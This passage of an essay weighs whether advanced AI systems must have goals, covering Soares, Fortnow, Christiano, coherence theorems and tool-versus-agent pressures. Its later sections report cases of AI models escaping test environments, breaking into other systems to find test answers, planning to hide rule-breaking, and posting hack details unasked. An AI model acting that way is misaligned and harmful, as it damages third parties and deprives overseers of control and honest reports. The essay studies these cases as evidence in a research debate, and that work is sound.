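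Soares and Yudkowsky developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope. He answered that an AI that mostly does what people want during training may do something very different once it is more capable.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied to the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He writes that a computer follows simple instructions, and that people's inability to understand a complicated program isn't evidence that it has desires. If an AI behaves as though it has goals, he attributes that to its training. Fortnow worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

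One of Fortnow's readers asked whether brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, a system can follow simple rules at one level and have goals at another. Fortnow's argument also doesn't address Soares's sense of wanting, which concerns only what a system reliably brings about. AlphaZero, for example, reliably wins games even if it has no wish to win. Fortnow's objection to the step from "we can describe it as having preferences" to "its preferences will conflict with ours" is stronger, since we can't tell from the description alone which preferences the system has.

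Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Soares that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behavioural sense. But in his reply to the post, he says Soares overstates the connection between wanting and long tasks. Soares had said that AI couldn't yet write a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. Christiano points out that a writer could decide what will happen, note it down, and then plant hints of it while writing, none of which seems to require much wanting.

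### A forecast about novels

Another reader answered Soares with a forecast, giving a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels at least as good as those in a typical American bookshop. To meet that standard, blind judges would have to prefer the AI's novel to a randomly chosen one at least half the time. If AI could do this, the reader gave an 85% chance that an AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these estimates imply a probability of about 60% (0.7 × 0.85) that a system without general goals could write such novels by that date.

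The forecast probably failed, although the available studies don't include the contest it described. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 blind judgements of passages of up to 450 words. When the AI worked from a prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing favoured the human passages about eightfold on quality. The 516 general readers picked the AI's passage in 50 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. General readers may well have liked the AI's prose, but the passages were too short for a plot.

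AI did worse at whole books. *AutoFiction*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes a platform where readers leave reviews and comments on 41 AI-written books. Readers found interesting descriptions and ideas, but the novels often lost coherence over long stretches, repeated themselves and had weak dialogue. If these faults were still common in 2026, AI novels probably weren't winning half of such contests in 2025.

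The missed forecast is only slight evidence for Soares. His view predicts that systems without wants will lose coherence over a long book, and they did. But weak dialogue has nothing to do with wanting, and repetition may come from the same mechanism that makes agents copy earlier parts of their own record. The second half of the forecast was even harder to judge because nobody had agreed how to tell whether a system was "tool-like", so even a brilliant AI novel would have left the two sides disagreeing about what kind of system wrote it.

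### What consistency does and doesn't require

Some people have tried to show mathematically that a very intelligent system must have goals, using what are known as coherence arguments. These start from the example of a dealer who repeatedly profits from an agent whose preferences among paintings are circular. Such an agent is doing worse than it could by its own standards, so an intelligent agent should remove the inconsistency. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions acts as if it assigned every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility.

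Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, explains why they don't reach the conclusion. Take any agent at all, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Define its utility as

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Over 100 steps the agent scores 100, and any agent that behaved differently would score less, so a robot that only twitches on the floor maximises its utility. The same construction made the delivery robot optimal when it circled the block, and it works for every possible behaviour. Knowing that a system is a utility maximiser therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour, and it doesn't imply that the system will gather resources or resist being switched off.

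The argument lacks a premise that the system cares about how the world turns out, rather than which actions it takes. Yudkowsky has replied that training makes this premise true, because an environment that scores results will weed out behaviour that keeps returning to where it started. He may be right, but this is a claim about how developers train AI, and the theorem offers very little support for it. Shah has written that deep reinforcement learning will probably lead to strongly goal-directed systems, but he objects to inferring goal-directedness from intelligence alone.

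Others doubt the theorems' relevance on different grounds. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the well-known Dutch book theorems, which are about bettors who can be made to lose, constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah has answered the wrong question, because coherence arguments matter if they make goals more likely, even if they don't make them certain. She thinks they do make goals more likely, because an agent can look consistent from the outside and still have internal conflicts.

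Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and finally takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for less than he had at $5. Under Shah's construction, this need not be a mistake, since the program might have wanted exactly that series of purchases. But if it actually prefers both a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program, its makers and its competitors all have some reason to correct this. The corrected version will probably pursue its owner's interests more single-mindedly, and is much less likely to come to prefer one particular series of purchases.

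Grace seems right about the direction of the pressure. She is careful about its strength, noting that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years and that a system with nothing like preferences may not be subject to it at all. Her example also shows that the pressure implies little for reading 3. The reformed assistant serves its owner better, and consistency gives it no reason to acquire a project of its own. But if a system already has a mild lasting aim, becoming more consistent could make it pursue that aim more effectively.

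### The pressure to build agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that even if intelligence doesn't require goals, developers may add them because they are useful. A tool that only advises has to wait for a person. If a job takes 500 steps and each takes two minutes to approve, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. Firms that let the system act will tend to outcompete firms that don't. Gwern adds that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think are actions, and a system can get better at them through practice. This is close to Byrnes's point about choosing thoughts.

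The commercial half of this forecast has come true, since the leading companies all sell agents. But an agent doesn't need standing drives to save its owner those 17 hours. Shah suggested that a person could decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. He also distinguished an assistant that pursues some outcome from one that pursues whatever its user is currently after. If the user drops the outcome, the second assistant drops it too, so it has much less reason to defend that outcome against the user. Drexler's arrangement saves time by having people choose between whole plans instead of approving each step.

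*The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a more specific account of how AI could acquire drives. Early language models learned to predict text, and people came to think that such systems had no goals. Companies then trained them on coding, hacking and games, rewarding success. According to the essay, this training gives a model goals at several levels: to succeed at the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that worked in training, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general.

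Only the last two would count as standing drives, and there is some evidence for one of them. The essay describes how GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use. This is a lasting disposition that operates without an instruction, much like that of the patient who had to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Because the habit contributed nothing to the model's competence, it gives little support to Reading 3, the claim that planning needs such drives, but it does show that training can leave drives behind by accident.

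### Agents at work

When Soares wrote, AI could not yet manage long tasks, but that has begun to change. In 2026, as *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts, an OpenAI model taking a security test got out of its testing environment and broke into another company's systems, apparently to look for the answers. The attack took many thousands of actions. If the ability to carry out long tasks comes with wanting, a model that can manage this should show the behaviour Soares described.

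In one respect it does, since the model found a way past a barrier, although the test invited hacking and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The essay also describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which came across the answers to a test on a badly configured machine. A tool that puts a model's internal activity into words showed Mythos working out how to hide what it had done, so it seems to have known that it was breaking the rules. In another case, Mythos hacked its way onto the open internet and then, without being asked, posted details of the hack on obscure public websites.

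These cases fit Soares's picture of a system that treats a barrier as something to get past. They are much weaker evidence of standing drives, because the most natural explanation is that the models were pursuing their assigned tasks. The posts are harder to explain this way, since nobody had asked for them, but a single episode can't show a lasting disposition. To show a standing drive, researchers would need to find an agent that pursued the same outcome across unrelated tasks, especially where doing so made it worse at them. In the tests of stated preferences, the models' rankings partly changed with the task. The agents that drifted from their goals seemed to be falling into repetition more than pursuing a competing goal.

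The distinction is less reassuring for safety than Drexler's title might suggest. A break-in does the same damage whether the system wanted something for itself or only wanted to finish a test. The essay illustrates this with the old thought experiment of an AI that converts the world into paperclips because somebody asked for paperclips. An assigned goal is enough to cause that if the system pursues it hard and nobody has made it care about the restrictions. The distinction matters more for how people can respond. If the assignment is the problem, they can narrow it, set a time limit or end it, but a drive that carried over from one task to the next would survive all three.

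A personal agent that manages someone's email or travel makes the distinction even less clear, because it may act without a new request. The philosopher Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks an AI system anything, it will sit there impassively until the end of time. That fairly describes a bare language model, but not every program built around one.

However, an agent can act without a new request from its user simply because a program shows the model her inbox every hour and prompts it to check whether anything needs doing. The model is still only responding to prompts, and the lasting aim belongs to the user, who asked the agent to manage her travel and can cancel the arrangement. Boudry contrasts the narrow, changeable targets of such systems with the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every context and come with an urge for self-preservation. By that standard,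 an agent that checks flights every hour for a year is no closer to having a drive than a thermostat is. But if the agent began to resist being cancelled, or kept checking flights after its user had stopped travelling, the hourly prompts would no longer be enough to explain its behaviour.

The professor answered questions well but never began a conversation. Patients like him often need repeated urging to finish a task, which suggested that long work might depend on drives. Agents that can take thousands of actions to get the answers to one test are some evidence against this. The software around them partly keeps them going by calling the model again after every step. Training probably accounts for the rest, by rewarding attempts that reach the end. It may leave the model with a general readiness to persist, which is lasting but has no object until someone supplies a task. The professor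 lost something like that readiness along with his own projects, but a machine could have it without ever having had projects of its own.
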